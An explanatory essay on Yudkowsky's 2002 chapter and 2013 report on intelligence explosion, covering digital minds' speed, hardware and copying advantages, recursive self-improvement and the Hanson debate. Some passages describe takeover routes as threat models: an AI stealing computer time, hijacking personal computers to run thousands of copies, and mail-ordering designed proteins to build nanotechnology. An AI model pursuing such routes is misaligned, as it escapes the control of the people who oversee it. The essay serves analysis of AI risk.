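# "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence": Yudkowsky on the advantages of digital minds and fast takeoff

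## The two texts and the theory of mind behind them

In writing about advanced AI, "takeoff" means AI's progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long this would take. A hard takeoff, which some of them call "FOOM", would take anywhere from minutes to perhaps a few years, leaving people little time to react. In a slow takeoff, AI would stay near the human level for a long while, so governments and companies could adjust along the way.

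The British statistician I. J. Good gave an early reason to think so in 1965, when he described an "intelligence explosion" in which a sufficiently capable machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one, until the latest machine had left human intelligence far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, developed the idea in two texts. The first, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", is a book chapter that he drafted in 2002 and that appeared in print in 2007. In it he lists advantages that a mind running on computers could have over a human one and introduces seed AI, his term for an AI designed to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself. The second, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), is a report on how much further intelligence results from a gain in intelligence.

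In Part III, where Yudkowsky discusses self-improving AI, he concludes that nobody has grounds for expecting AI to linger in the human range. This is a claim about where AI will stop, not how fast it will progress. He writes that past the point where an AI can keep improving itself without human programmers, we have "no idea how fast progress will occur". So the chapter is not, strictly speaking, an argument for a hard takeoff, and the phrase does not occur in Part III.

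### From mailing list to printed book

Yudkowsky posted the draft on 7 April 2002 to SL4, an e-mail list about the future of AI. He then worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Two weeks after posting the draft, he announced the paper more widely (Yudkowsky, 2002) as a chapter for a forthcoming volume, "Real AI". In another notice, *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, he presented it as his institute's "shot" at a general theory of intelligence. The volume came out five years after the draft as Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007).

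In 2008 Yudkowsky debated takeoff at length with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. MIRI published their exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in 2013, the same year as the report on returns.

Part III is almost the same in Yudkowsky's online draft, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), and in the text printed five years later. Both have the same ten advantages, stages of development and conclusion, so either version will do for studying the takeoff argument. Yudkowsky did change some of the wording. Readers "averse" to talk of sophisticated AI became readers "allergic" to it, and the human mind, which had "surprising flaws" in the draft, became "an astonishingly flimsy piece of work". He did not update the hardware figures, and the printed text still compares the brain with a personal computer "circa 2002".

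### Five levels instead of one principle

Most of the chapter sets out Yudkowsky's theory of what intelligence consists of, which he called deliberative general intelligence, and does not discuss takeoff. He developed the theory in opposition to what he called physics envy, the search for one simple process that would explain thought as a few equations explain motion. By his account, AI researchers had spent most of fifty years trying one such process after another and abandoning each when it failed to produce a mind. His favourite example is Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb. Hardly anyone, including Lenat, reused its ideas. Yudkowsky guesses that researchers dismissed Eurisko as a failed hypothesis when they should have kept it as a tool.

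In place of a single key he proposed a system of specialised parts that depend on one another, as the organs of a body do. Take away a person's heart and you do not get a less efficient person. He arranged the parts on five levels, each built on the one below:

- Code, the bottom layer. Its counterpart in a human being is neurons.
- Sensory modalities, such as vision, where layers of detectors pick features out of raw input. Yudkowsky held that the layers also work in reverse, from high-level features down to details, and that mental images come about this way.
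- Concepts, which a mind learns from experience and can impose on an image.
- Thoughts, which are one-time combinations of concepts that alter the imagery currently in mind.
- Deliberation, the running cycle in which thoughts change the imagery and the imagery prompts more thoughts, in pursuit of some goal or answer.

To show how much happens at the lower levels, Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a triangular light bulb, immediately and without reasoning. He saw a glass pyramid with smoothed edges. Some process must have selected shape, rather than colour or line width, as the relevant part of "triangular". A flat triangle then conflicted with a solid bulb, so a pyramid replaced it, and its edges were rounded because sharp glass cuts. He estimates that all this took less than a second. Since he assumes a neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, it had to take fewer than 200 consecutive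 steps. A program in which "light bulb" is only a label has none of these processes.

Yudkowsky made the same point with arithmetic. A processor adds two 32-bit numbers by applying a few rules to the bits. A team that didn't know the rules might try to store every sum as a separate fact. Each number can take 2<sup>32</sup> values, so the table would need 2<sup>64</sup> entries, about eighteen billion billion. He suspected that much of AI's old trouble with common sense arose because researchers were writing down, one by one, the results of a lower level that they had left out. He admitted that the analogy was partly unfair and by itself proved nothing about AI.

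### What evolution cannot do

Part III needs much less than this from the theory. It needs the account of how minds come to exist.

Evolution makes random changes to genes and keeps those that help immediately. It cannot plan, so two changes that would help together but do harm separately have almost no chance of spreading. In Yudkowsky's toy calculation, an eye needs five genes, and each occurs independently in a fifth of the population, so only (1/5)<sup>5</sup>, or one animal in 3,125, has a complete eye. A new part can therefore spread only when the parts it relies on are already common.

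His best example is the genetic code. DNA has 64 three-letter words, but they stand for only 20 amino acids plus a stop signal, so many are duplicates. Evolution has never widened the range of possible proteins by assigning one of the duplicates to a new amino acid, because every gene that uses the word would go wrong at once unless millions of other changes arrived with it. Programmers make coordinated changes like this all the time, which they call refactoring, but Yudkowsky writes that evolution never does.

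Yudkowsky infers that the human mind still reflects how it evolved. By his figures, modern humans have existed for 50,000 to 100,000 years, which is long enough for selection to adjust quantities but hardly long enough to build a complex new organ. The older parts of the brain have therefore never adapted to the deliberate thought that now runs on top of them. General intelligence came last, after our ancestors already had very complex minds. An AI project can reverse this order. Under the seed AI plan, it starts with a crude but complete mind and uses whatever intelligence that mind has, however feeble, to help build the rest.

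Yudkowsky acknowledges some of the contrast's limits. Evolution has had an immense amount of time, and he thinks that on the simpler levels its accumulated effort is probably more than a reasonably sized team of programmers could match. He also warns designers against simplifying the human design too confidently. For instance, the brain's machinery for recognising faces looks like a human peculiarity, but there is evidence that it also serves fine visual expertise in general. The argument therefore gives good reason to think that better designs exist which evolution could not reach, but it does not establish how hard they are to find, and much of the later dispute about takeoff is about that difficulty.

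### The readers of 2002

The first detailed reply came within a day, from Ben Houston, a fourth-year student of cognitive science and neuroscience in Ottawa. In *RE: PAPER: Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Houston (2002) disputed Yudkowsky's claim that thinking is serial overall, arguing that it is parallel at every level. He pointed out that some neurons reach about 1,000 firings a second, with 200 nearer the median. He also wondered why the section on thought never mentioned working memory, psychology's established term for what it seemed to describe. These points correct the psychology, and even the correction to neuron speed, a factor of five, makes little difference to a comparison with chips that execute billions of steps a second.

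Goertzel, the book's co-editor, had deeper doubts. In *RE: DGI Paper*, he complained that Yudkowsky used words such as "perception", "imagery" and "concept" in his own senses without defining them well enough (Goertzel, 2002). When Yudkowsky insisted that all abstract thought involves some kind of imagery, Goertzel answered that his own mind did not seem to work that way, and that both of them were relying on introspection because the science was not advanced enough to settle the question. He thought the five levels could "stand" but not "run", because they were enough for dogs and bunnies but human creativity needed a further process that opens up concepts and recombines their contents. A few hours earlier, Yudkowsky had written that human concepts do not form that way (Yudkowsky, 2002, *Re: DGI Paper*). He was still answering Goertzel on 4 May, but neither offered evidence that could have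 changed the other's mind.

The theory drew little attention outside the list. In *Re: The nature of academia*, part of a November 2002 thread, Yudkowsky wrote that he would be happy to see even a small handful of people who agreed with the paper for correct reasons. He said he had written it as clearly as he could and did not feel obliged to spend his life persuading academics. Years later, a member of LessWrong, a forum where Yudkowsky's essays had a large following, posted an invitation to re-read and discuss the chapter, and the post received two comments.

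### What Yudkowsky took back

By 2008 Yudkowsky had turned against "Levels of Organization" too. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), one of a series of essays about his past mistakes, he says that he had been describing human intelligence while believing he was describing AI. He thought of himself as an opponent of humanlike designs, yet he "was still looking to the human brain for inspiration". Soon after the draft went online, a reader named Emil Gilliam had asked why an AI should have the same levels of organisation as the human mind, if the human mind is a makeshift product of natural selection. Yudkowsky replied then that a completely alien mind might be possible in theory but was probably too difficult for human engineers to create, because they would not understand it while building it. In 2008 he called that an excuse, arguing that people who do not understand flight suppose that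 a flying machine needs feathers, while someone who does understand it can build the machine in almost any shape.

His view changed while he was writing a story about a physical device that forces certain outcomes without thought or evolution. The device gave him a third case beside natural selection and human intelligence, and from the three he generalised to what he called an optimization process, meaning anything that confines the future to a narrow range of possible outcomes. He stopped treating the human architecture as the place to start, and he stopped treating evolution and intelligence as the only two kinds of designer. Blind selection and planning with foresight still seemed to him almost absolutely different. In another essay, *Dreams of AI Design*, he also undercuts the method of the light bulb exercise, arguing that living inside a mind teaches a person very little about how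 to build one.

These retractions leave most of the takeoff argument intact. The theory mainly supplied a recipe for building the first general AI. Yudkowsky gave up that recipe, but Part III is about "minds-in-general" and applies only if somebody has already built a general intelligence. Transistors are faster than neurons, and programs can absorb new hardware, whether or not thought has five levels. A few of the advantages he lists do draw on the theory. For example, he proposes giving an AI a sense for program code comparable to human vision, an idea that means little without the theory's level of sensory modalities.

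### Large networks and the attack on simple principles

Nobody has since built a powerful AI that way. The leading systems are large neural networks trained by one very general method. Their makers adjust billions of numbers a little at a time until the network predicts text well, then adjust them further to make good answers more likely. Programmers do not code a visual modality or a level of concepts into the network. The approach the paper criticized as physics envy therefore appears to have worked.

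In 2002, Yudkowsky called neural networks generic but not general, a difference he explains to Goertzel in *Patterns and intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002). Goertzel counted one thing as a pattern in another if it resembled the other and a smaller program could produce it. Yudkowsky asked instead whether it gave a useful approximation with less computation. In his chess example, Garry Kasparov held his own against the computer Deep Blue while considering about two positions a second to the machine's two billion (the usual figure is 200 million, but the difference doesn't affect the argument). Deep Blue's procedure is far simpler to write down, but Kasparov's makes the game far more tractable. Yudkowsky thought neural networks and simulated evolution could be applied to any problem but made few problems much easier.

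A fair defence starts from that same test, which fits the training method but not the network it produces. The method is simple and uses a great deal of computation, whereas the trained network reduces the computation needed to solve an enormous range of problems, and so counts as general by Yudkowsky's own standard. He never denied that a simple process could produce a complicated mind. He told Goertzel that evolution had done so by using an unreasonable amount of computation. He had also written that programmers can train a network on any problem whose difficulty is mild enough relative to the available computing power, which has since grown enormously. The attack on simplicity may well be right as a claim about finished minds, since a trained network consists of billions of numbers rather than a unifying equation.

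The theory was wrong as advice to builders. Yudkowsky expected people to need a detailed understanding of the levels before anything would work. He also told Goertzel that a young AI could not learn from the internet, because the parts simple enough to learn from were too simple to be useful. Without prior experience of the world, the rest would be like a Chinese dictionary, written in Chinese, to someone who knows no language. Language models later learned largely from web text. Goertzel was closer to right, though he imagined the AI starting on financial and biological databases and learning language later.

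The mistake matters a good deal for Part III's discussion of self-modification. Yudkowsky pictured the first general AI as something its makers had designed part by part, so that it could study the design and rework it. A network produced by training has no such design for its makers or itself to study. The mistake hardly affects the advantages of speed, hardware and copying, which any program has because it runs on a computer.

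## Speed, added hardware and copying

Yudkowsky lists the advantages of human minds before those of digital ones. People have general intelligence, years of experience of the world and some 10<sup>14</sup> synapses (the connections between neurons) working in parallel, and the AI of 2002 had nothing comparable. He thought they probably also had far more raw computing power than any supercomputer, if one signal at a synapse counts as one arithmetic operation. Neurons are naturally good at recognising and completing patterns, which a computer might need a great deal of computation to simulate, and the human mind is software already known to work.

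Ordinary programs don't get bored or lose their place in a long task, and they run through simple steps very quickly. Yudkowsky warned against assuming that AI would inherit all these strengths. In the version of the chapter in Goertzel and Pennachin's volume, he writes that a real AI is no more a computer program than a human being is a cell. Early language models bore out the warning. They often got long multiplications wrong, even though they ran on chips that multiply almost flawlessly.

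### Serial speed

A chip that executes two billion steps a second is ten million times as fast as a neuron firing 200 times a second, the limit Yudkowsky gives. The brain makes up for its slow neurons by using a vast number of them at once.

A computer can imitate the brain's parallelism by what Yudkowsky describes as burning serial speed to generate parallel power. A chip has time for ten million steps between one firing of a neuron and the next, so it could spend ten steps on each of a million simulated neurons, one after another. A brain cannot use extra neurons to match the computer's serial speed. If step B needs the result of step A, a billion more neurons won't let B begin before A has ended.

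If the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> synapses each signal 200 times a second, they perform 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, and a single chip doing two billion a second would need nearly four months to match one second of brain activity. Yudkowsky therefore claimed a smaller advantage for AI than the ratio of chip speed to synapse speed suggests. He expected an AI's simple, routine thinking to run orders of magnitude faster than its more demanding thought, and its full intelligence to be faster than a human's only if it had enough hardware or was efficient enough.

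In the 2013 report Yudkowsky calls the underlying quantity serial causal depth, meaning the number of events that can happen one after another, each depending on the last. He thinks time as an economic resource amounts to this depth. For example, nobody could invent the transistor until somebody else had discovered electricity and passed the news on. A nonstop conversation with one remark every five seconds would reach about 10<sup>12</sup> remarks in 150,000 years. A 2013 processor performs about 10<sup>14</sup> steps in a day. Since a processor step is usually much simpler than a remark, the comparison indicates how long a computer's chains of reasoning could be, not how much reasoning it does.

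Language models leave much of that capacity for consecutive steps unused. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, produces each word or fragment of a word by passing the text through 96 layers in sequence, with an enormous amount of parallel arithmetic inside each layer. The number of layers is close to the roughly one hundred consecutive steps that neuroscientists allow for a one-second act of human perception. Newer models gain more steps by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In 2002 Yudkowsky listed massive parallelism as something computers lacked, and chip makers have since supplied it.

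### A sixfold increase in 3.9 years

Yudkowsky compares the growth of brain capacity in human evolution with the growth of computing power. The change from *Australopithecus* to modern humans took about five million years. Skull capacity tripled relative to body size, and the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important in planning, doubled relative to the size expected for a primate with a brain that large. Together these make a sixfold increase in prefrontal capacity. In the version of Moore's law he used, computing power doubles every 18 months. A sixfold increase is log<sub>2</sub> 6, or about 2.58 doublings, which would take about 3.9 years at that rate.

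This calculation compares only amounts of hardware. Evolution spent those five million years redesigning the brain as well as enlarging it, and Yudkowsky concedes that intelligence is more software than hardware, so the two figures can't be used to predict how fast AI will get smarter. They do illustrate that a digital mind can keep adding hardware, while a person is limited to one brain. He adds that an AI project need not wait for Moore's law, because an impressive result could attract funding for hundreds of times as much computing power.

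The remark about money was a better forecast than the calculation. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. At that pace, a sixfold increase takes a little over a year. Better chips account for only part of this growth. Developers also used money attracted by earlier results to buy many more chips and run them for longer.

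Yudkowsky had by then come to expect less from faster hardware. At seventeen he used to ask what would happen once computers did the research that makes computers faster. If researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and the researchers are programs running on those computers, then after the first doubling they think twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the endless series fits into four years. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, calls this a speed explosion and notes that it would continue only until it met some bottleneck, such as the time needed to build the computers.

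By 2013 Yudkowsky doubted that hardware speed would be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion. Individual processors had barely become faster since 2004, and chip factories take so long to build that an AI would sooner spread onto existing computers. Above all, he expected better algorithms to matter more. He remarked that the dominant species on the planet is not the one with the fastest neurons. He still thought that incredibly fast thinking would arrive at some stage, but considered it pointless to predict when AI would arrive by plotting Moore's law.

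Forethought's later *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes between an explosion driven by software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs greater chip production as well. Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario starts as the first kind, with the AI rewriting its own programs and buying or stealing time on other people's machines. Forethought's researchers point out that the other two kinds remain possible even if software improvements alone are too weak to sustain an explosion.

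Events since 2013 count partly against Yudkowsky's weighting. Much the same kind of network kept improving as developers gave it more data and computing power, and this growth in scale drove a large part of the progress. Algorithms also improved greatly, and it is hard to divide the credit because some improvements only help at large scale. Still, the growth of computing power was one of the more useful guides in 2013 to what came next. Yudkowsky did allow for this, writing that he knew relatively little about the returns on size and could not rule out that some large agency would develop AI on huge amounts of hardware from the beginning, which is roughly what happened.

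### Sharing thoughts and copying minds

Copying is not among the chapter's ten advantages. The closest is what Yudkowsky calls agglomerativity, the ability of AIs to pool their minds. He suggests that AIs could share thoughts, memories and skills in the form they store them, whereas people have to put them into words. The distinction between a group and an individual might then be peculiar to humans. He even considers it possible that no project would ever choose to divide its hardware among several AIs. On this view, people work in groups because nobody can build one big human. He observes that six humans have a fair advantage over one, while one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

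This is closer to an argument for one large mind than for many copies. Yudkowsky does include the technical basis of copying, "lossless serialization", in a list of operations that suit computers. The term means saving a program's complete state so that a computer can restore it exactly. He drew no conclusion about duplicate minds from it until the 2013 report, where he contrasts the years of schooling that every new scientist needs with "Xeroxing another copy of Einstein".

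Sotala had made copyability a separate item the year before. A child needs two or three decades before it can do productive work, while a digital mind can copy itself as fast as it can find hardware. Sotala estimated that an AI might run about 12,000 copies of itself if it hijacked personal computers as criminals do. He assumed a network of 350,000 machines, each a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012, and a mind that needs 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. He also argued that copies could cooperate better than people, because minds with identical goals have no reason to leave the work to one another.

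Most of the advantages on Sotala's list depend on hardware continuing to improve or on minds being easy to modify, and he left open how far either condition would hold. He also suspected that hard takeoff had received too much attention, since digital minds that developed over years or decades would also be dangerous. John Danaher, who discussed the list for the IEET, a technology ethics institute, used the name "Decisive Advantage Thesis" for the claim that such advantages might be decisive. The label is useful because an AI could have every advantage on the list to some degree and still not have enough to prevail.

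In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom added the speed of internal signals to the comparison. Signals travel at no more than about 120 metres a second along nerve fibres but can approach the speed of light in a machine, so a machine could be far larger than a brain and still work as a single unit. Bostrom also listed duplication, memory sharing and the coordination of goals as advantages. He distinguished three forms of superintelligence: a mind that is merely fast, a large group of minds that works well together, and a mind of better quality.

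Copying has arrived well before the direct sharing of thoughts. A company can train a model once and then run thousands of identical copies, each with everything the model learned in training. But when those copies work together as agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own), they mostly communicate through written messages, much as people do.

### Do large groups think well?

Yudkowsky's case for copying rests partly on the claim that people combine their thinking poorly, which he illustrates with a chess game. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against a World Team. More than 50,000 people took part at least once and about 5,000 voted on a typical move, with four young chess stars coordinating them and a fifth master advising. Yudkowsky roughly estimates that the team had 10<sup>18</sup> synapses to Kasparov's 10<sup>14</sup>. Kasparov won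 after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never spent so much effort on anything in his life.

He grants that having many players helped, because the team played far better than its strongest individual members. But nobody on the team could analyse a position and copy the resulting state of mind to a hundred team-mates, each of whom would pursue a slightly different line. In a footnote he adds that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's forum during the game, while the team had no access to Kasparov's thoughts, and that this weakens the evidence "substantially". The evidence was thin even without that, because many voters were weak players whose synapses contributed little, and a majority vote is a crude way to combine opinions.

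Yudkowsky judged that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the number of scientists had grown enormously. If the cause is that discoveries have to build on one another, a million copied scientists would face the same delays as human ones. If the cause is funding, status and slow communication, copies of one AI might avoid it. Yudkowsky leaned towards the second explanation, but admitted that the sociology of science was not his field.

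Amdahl's law gives a formula for the first, and Sotala applies it to digital minds. If *n* processors can share a fraction *f* of a task, they finish the task 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast as one processor would. When *f* is 0.9, a thousand processors give a speed-up of about 9.9, and no number of processors can give more than 10. Sotala also mentions the computer scientist John Gustafson's reply that people with more processors usually take on larger problems, in which the shareable part is bigger.

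OpenAI tested this in 2026 with a large team of AI agents. In September it released *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which contains an internal system's proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point at which the speed becomes infinite, in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. The team consisted of 10,000 agents and worked for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). Formal verification, in which a computer checks every step, took a further 17 hours, according to Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026). The search alone comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of uninterrupted work by one agent, completed in less than four days.

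The result supports the case for copying, since extra agents would have added little if each step had depended on the one before. It is harder to say how much they added, because a hundred of the same agents might have needed slightly longer or much longer, and agents that think quickly can also fit a long chain of steps into 88 hours. The starting point is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague, which OpenAI denies having seen.

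### Waiting for experiments

In 2013 Yudkowsky used mathematics as the example of a field limited only by how fast its researchers think. He put astronomy and particle physics, which depends on expensive accelerators, at the other extreme. If all astronomers thought twice as fast, he wrote, they would just be twice as frustrated about telescope time. The objection to his argument is that developing most of the technology an AI would want is more like astronomy than mathematics.

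Yudkowsky answered that most laboratories close at night. If equipment were the limit, their owners would hardly leave it idle, so the limit must usually be the researchers, who need sleep. This is a good argument about researchers who think at human speed, but a weaker one about much faster researchers. Amdahl's formula applies here too. If thinking takes three quarters of a project's time and experiments take the rest, even infinitely fast thinkers will need a quarter of the original time.

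Yudkowsky saw part of this difficulty. He expected an AI to work on better instruments once instruments became the bottleneck, but he acknowledged that building them takes much longer than rewriting an algorithm. He also thought people should picture a whole fast civilisation locked in a box with slow internet access, rather than the fast mind trapped in a statue that they imagined. Such a civilisation would extract everything it could from data that others had already gathered and look for the quickest way to get better tools.

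Yudkowsky suggested that the quickest way to faster processors might be through protein structure prediction. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. An AI that could work out the shape from the sequence might design useful proteins by thought alone and e-mail the sequences to a commercial laboratory. It could then use the resulting proteins to build molecular factories, and use the factories to build the processors. If structure prediction was a purely cognitive problem, he wrote, molecular nanotechnology was "liable to follow very soon thereafter".

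In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from the AI company DeepMind, largely solved protein structure prediction. At CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, its typical error was about one ångström, roughly the size of an atom, and the next best method's was nearly three times as large. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, a post on LessWrong, describes why Yudkowsky thinks this success was predictable. He reasons that proteins fold reliably and that evolution has repeatedly found sequences that do so, which suggests a regularity that a network could learn with enough data and computing power. The post challenges that inference, though he was right about the outcome.

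Yudkowsky was wrong about the order of events. In his scenario, the AI solves the problem of protein structure only after it has used up the easy improvements to itself, but AlphaFold, a specialised network with no general intelligence, solved it first. AlphaFold learned from well over a hundred thousand structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. This fits his point about data that others had already gathered, though it also means that the slow experiments came first.

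Nanotechnology has not followed, partly because AlphaFold solved a narrower problem than the scenario requires. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University, distinguishes structure prediction from the many other problems called protein folding. AlphaFold 3, announced in 2024, also models proteins together with molecules such as DNA. But according to the *Quanta* magazine article *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It*, such tools cannot simulate how proteins change over time or model them inside cells. A molecular factory would need parts that move and work together. Biologists now design new proteins by computer, work for which David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but they still have to make and test their designs.

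Yudkowsky can reply that he was describing a superintelligence, which might supply the missing steps. Anyone who dismissed the nanotechnology route in 2008 would probably also have dismissed AlphaFold. The route therefore remains possible, but it is now hard to argue that structure prediction was the main obstacle.

Nobody has announced a laboratory result by a team of agents that compares with the Navier–Stokes proof. Agents can check a proof on the same computers they think with, and they lose little when an attempt fails. A protein designer has to order the molecule, wait for it and measure what it does. The fast mail-order laboratories that Yudkowsky had in mind in 2013 advertised a 72-hour turnaround, which is most of the time the 10,000 agents needed for their whole search.

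## An AI that improves its own design

Extra speed and copies let an AI do more of the thinking it can already do. Yudkowsky asks in sections 3.2 and 3.3 of the 2002 chapter what happens when an AI also changes how it thinks. People can do very little of this. They can think about their thoughts, but they can't inspect a single neuron or watch their brains form a memory, let alone alter the process. Yudkowsky jokes that if they could, they would make themselves enjoy the treadmill and feel less bored doing their taxes. A program could in principle read and rewrite every part of itself.

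### Starting with small parts

An AI that doesn't understand its own code gains nothing from having access to it. Yudkowsky expects the first general AI to be weak and to understand only small pieces of itself. It should therefore begin by improving parts whose success is easy to measure, and its programmers should supply the measure.

Yudkowsky compares a weak self-improving AI to an optimizing compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions and adjusts them to run faster. A skilled person may still do better on a short stretch of code, but the compiler does better overall because it can work through millions of instructions that people would find too tedious to optimize by hand. A weak AI could be useful in the same way at a slightly higher level of the design.

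Yudkowsky hoped for more from a sensory modality for code, which would let an AI perceive the structure of a program directly, from the programming language down to the machine instructions. People see a chair without deducing it from lines and colours, but they have to reason their way through a program. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who has no visual cortex and has to place one pixel at a time. He thought an AI with a sense for code might beat people at programming well before it matched them overall.

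This forecast has held up better than the mechanism behind it. Programming became one of the things language models do best, though nobody built a sense for code into them. They treat programs as text and learned from the enormous amount of code people had written. The advice about small, measurable parts has also held up. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which its Gemini models propose changes to a program and an automatic test scores them. AlphaEvolve sped up one routine used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

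### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky calls a process weakly self-improving when a roughly constant improver works on a growing store of material. His main example is human brains working on human knowledge. Knowledge can grow faster over time because knowing more makes it easier to learn more, but the brains stay almost the same. Another example is evolution working on our ancestors' genes.

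A process is strongly self-improving if the improvements also make the improver more capable. Suppose an AI improves the part of itself that looks for better algorithms. That part is now the work of both the AI and its programmers. If anything later makes the AI smarter, it can improve the part again. While the AI has reworked only a few small components, this second round of improvement will add little, and it may not lead to a third.

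Yudkowsky asks whether an AI that climbs one rung of a ladder of self-improvement can see enough new improvements from there to reach the next. He calls this the ladder question. An optimizing compiler gains nothing after the first round. If programmers run it on its own code, they get a faster compiler that makes exactly the same improvements as before. The chapter offers no way to measure the rungs. In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky replaces the ladder with *k*, the average number of further improvements that one improvement sets off.

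He divides the road to self-improvement into four stages, according to how much of the work the AI does:

1. The AI can do no more than an optimizing compiler, and it makes its programmers no more effective than an ordinary compiler would.
2. The AI understands a handful of its components and improves them, but this doesn't noticeably speed up the project.
3. The AI does a significant share of the work. Progress of the whole system still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity.
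4. The AI and the programmers make roughly the same kinds of improvements, but the programmers are better at it or have more time to think.

The list ends there because AI researchers of the time treated any talk of human-level AI as taboo. Yudkowsky names the missing stages anyway, one in which the AI contributes about as much as the people and one in which it contributes more. At some point along the way, the AI would reach open-ended self-improvement and progress could continue without programmers, but he had no idea where that point was.

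Yudkowsky also warns builders against starting with an unintelligent program and waiting for it to improve itself into a mind. Self-improvement, he writes, is "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". He also doesn't think the history of human knowledge can be used to predict how quickly an AI would improve. He argues that knowledge grew exponentially because a powerful intelligence was working on it from the beginning. An AI would begin with a weak one, so its growth might be slower than exponential at first and faster later.

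### Stopping at the human level

Section 3.3 contains the argument that AI would not stay at the human level for long. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Human intelligence is not a known limit. People are simply the first animals clever enough to build a civilisation and ask the question, and nothing in their history suggests that evolution had run out of improvements.
2. Even if evolution had reached a limit with neurons, programmers working with transistors would face different ones.
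3. An AI would have strengths that people lack and other ways to grow, including more hardware and changes to its own code.
4. To reach the human level and stay there, an AI would have to find all of these routes blocked at exactly that level, which would be an extraordinary coincidence.
5. There are therefore no grounds for expecting AI to spend an extended period in the human range.

This is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on anyone who expects a lasting stop, but it leaves out one way the human level could be special. A network that learns by predicting human writing has countless examples of human thought to learn from and none of anything better, so it might slow down near the top of our range because of its training data rather than any limit on minds. Developers have found a way past this where a computer can check the answer, since a program that checks proofs, for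 example, works just as well on a proof that no person would have found.

None of the five steps implies that an AI would cross the human range quickly. The argument would still hold if an AI took forty years to get from the level of a child to that of the best experts, and then kept going. To conclude that the crossing would be fast, Yudkowsky also needs the premise that the human range is narrow. He supplies it in a footnote to the 2013 report, where he says that people usually picture a scale running from the village idiot to Einstein, on which AI looks stuck at the bottom. He prefers a scale that starts with a rock and passes through bacteria, spiders, lizards, mice and chimpanzees before it gets to people, which puts the village idiot and Einstein close together.

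Chess programs took thirty years to go from beating a person in a tournament game to beating the world champion. Mac Hack, written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did the first in 1967, and Deep Blue did the second when it beat Kasparov in 1997. Programs then kept improving until no human player had a chance against them. In Go, progress was slow for most of the way and fast at the end. Programs could beat beginners by the 1990s and played like strong amateurs by about 2012, and in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Both games support the claim that AI wouldn't stop at the human level, but the slow progress in chess is evidence against the claim that the range of human ability is narrow.

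Progress in mathematics was much faster. In 2021 OpenAI reported that its best system correctly answered 55% of a set of primary-school word problems, while a small sample of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school students. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations followed in September 2026, five years after the word-problem result, and addressed a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

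This supports Yudkowsky's view of the range, but not his explanation of why AI would cross it quickly. Until late in those five years, people made most of the improvements, using much more money and computing power each year. AI can apparently cross the range quickly without much self-improvement. Present models are also uneven in the way he predicted when he called human-equivalent AI a "chimera". They can prove famous theorems but still do worse than an ordinary employee at some everyday work.

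### One project or the whole economy

AI could improve quickly without a single system leaving all the others behind. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one system would. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks investors to fund a set of tools useful for improving one another. The company plans to keep the improvements secret and use each generation of tools to build the next, until it can undercut most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why the same story should be more believable about a small team of AIs.

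Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team worked on this for years and in 1968 demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had foreseen the future in remarkable detail, but his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and no small team can supply them all.

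Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak because better software did not give the team better brains. Hanson listed factors that determine how far a leader gets ahead of its rivals, such as information leaks and whether quality depends on a few big choices or many small ones. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its input. He thought recursivity explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

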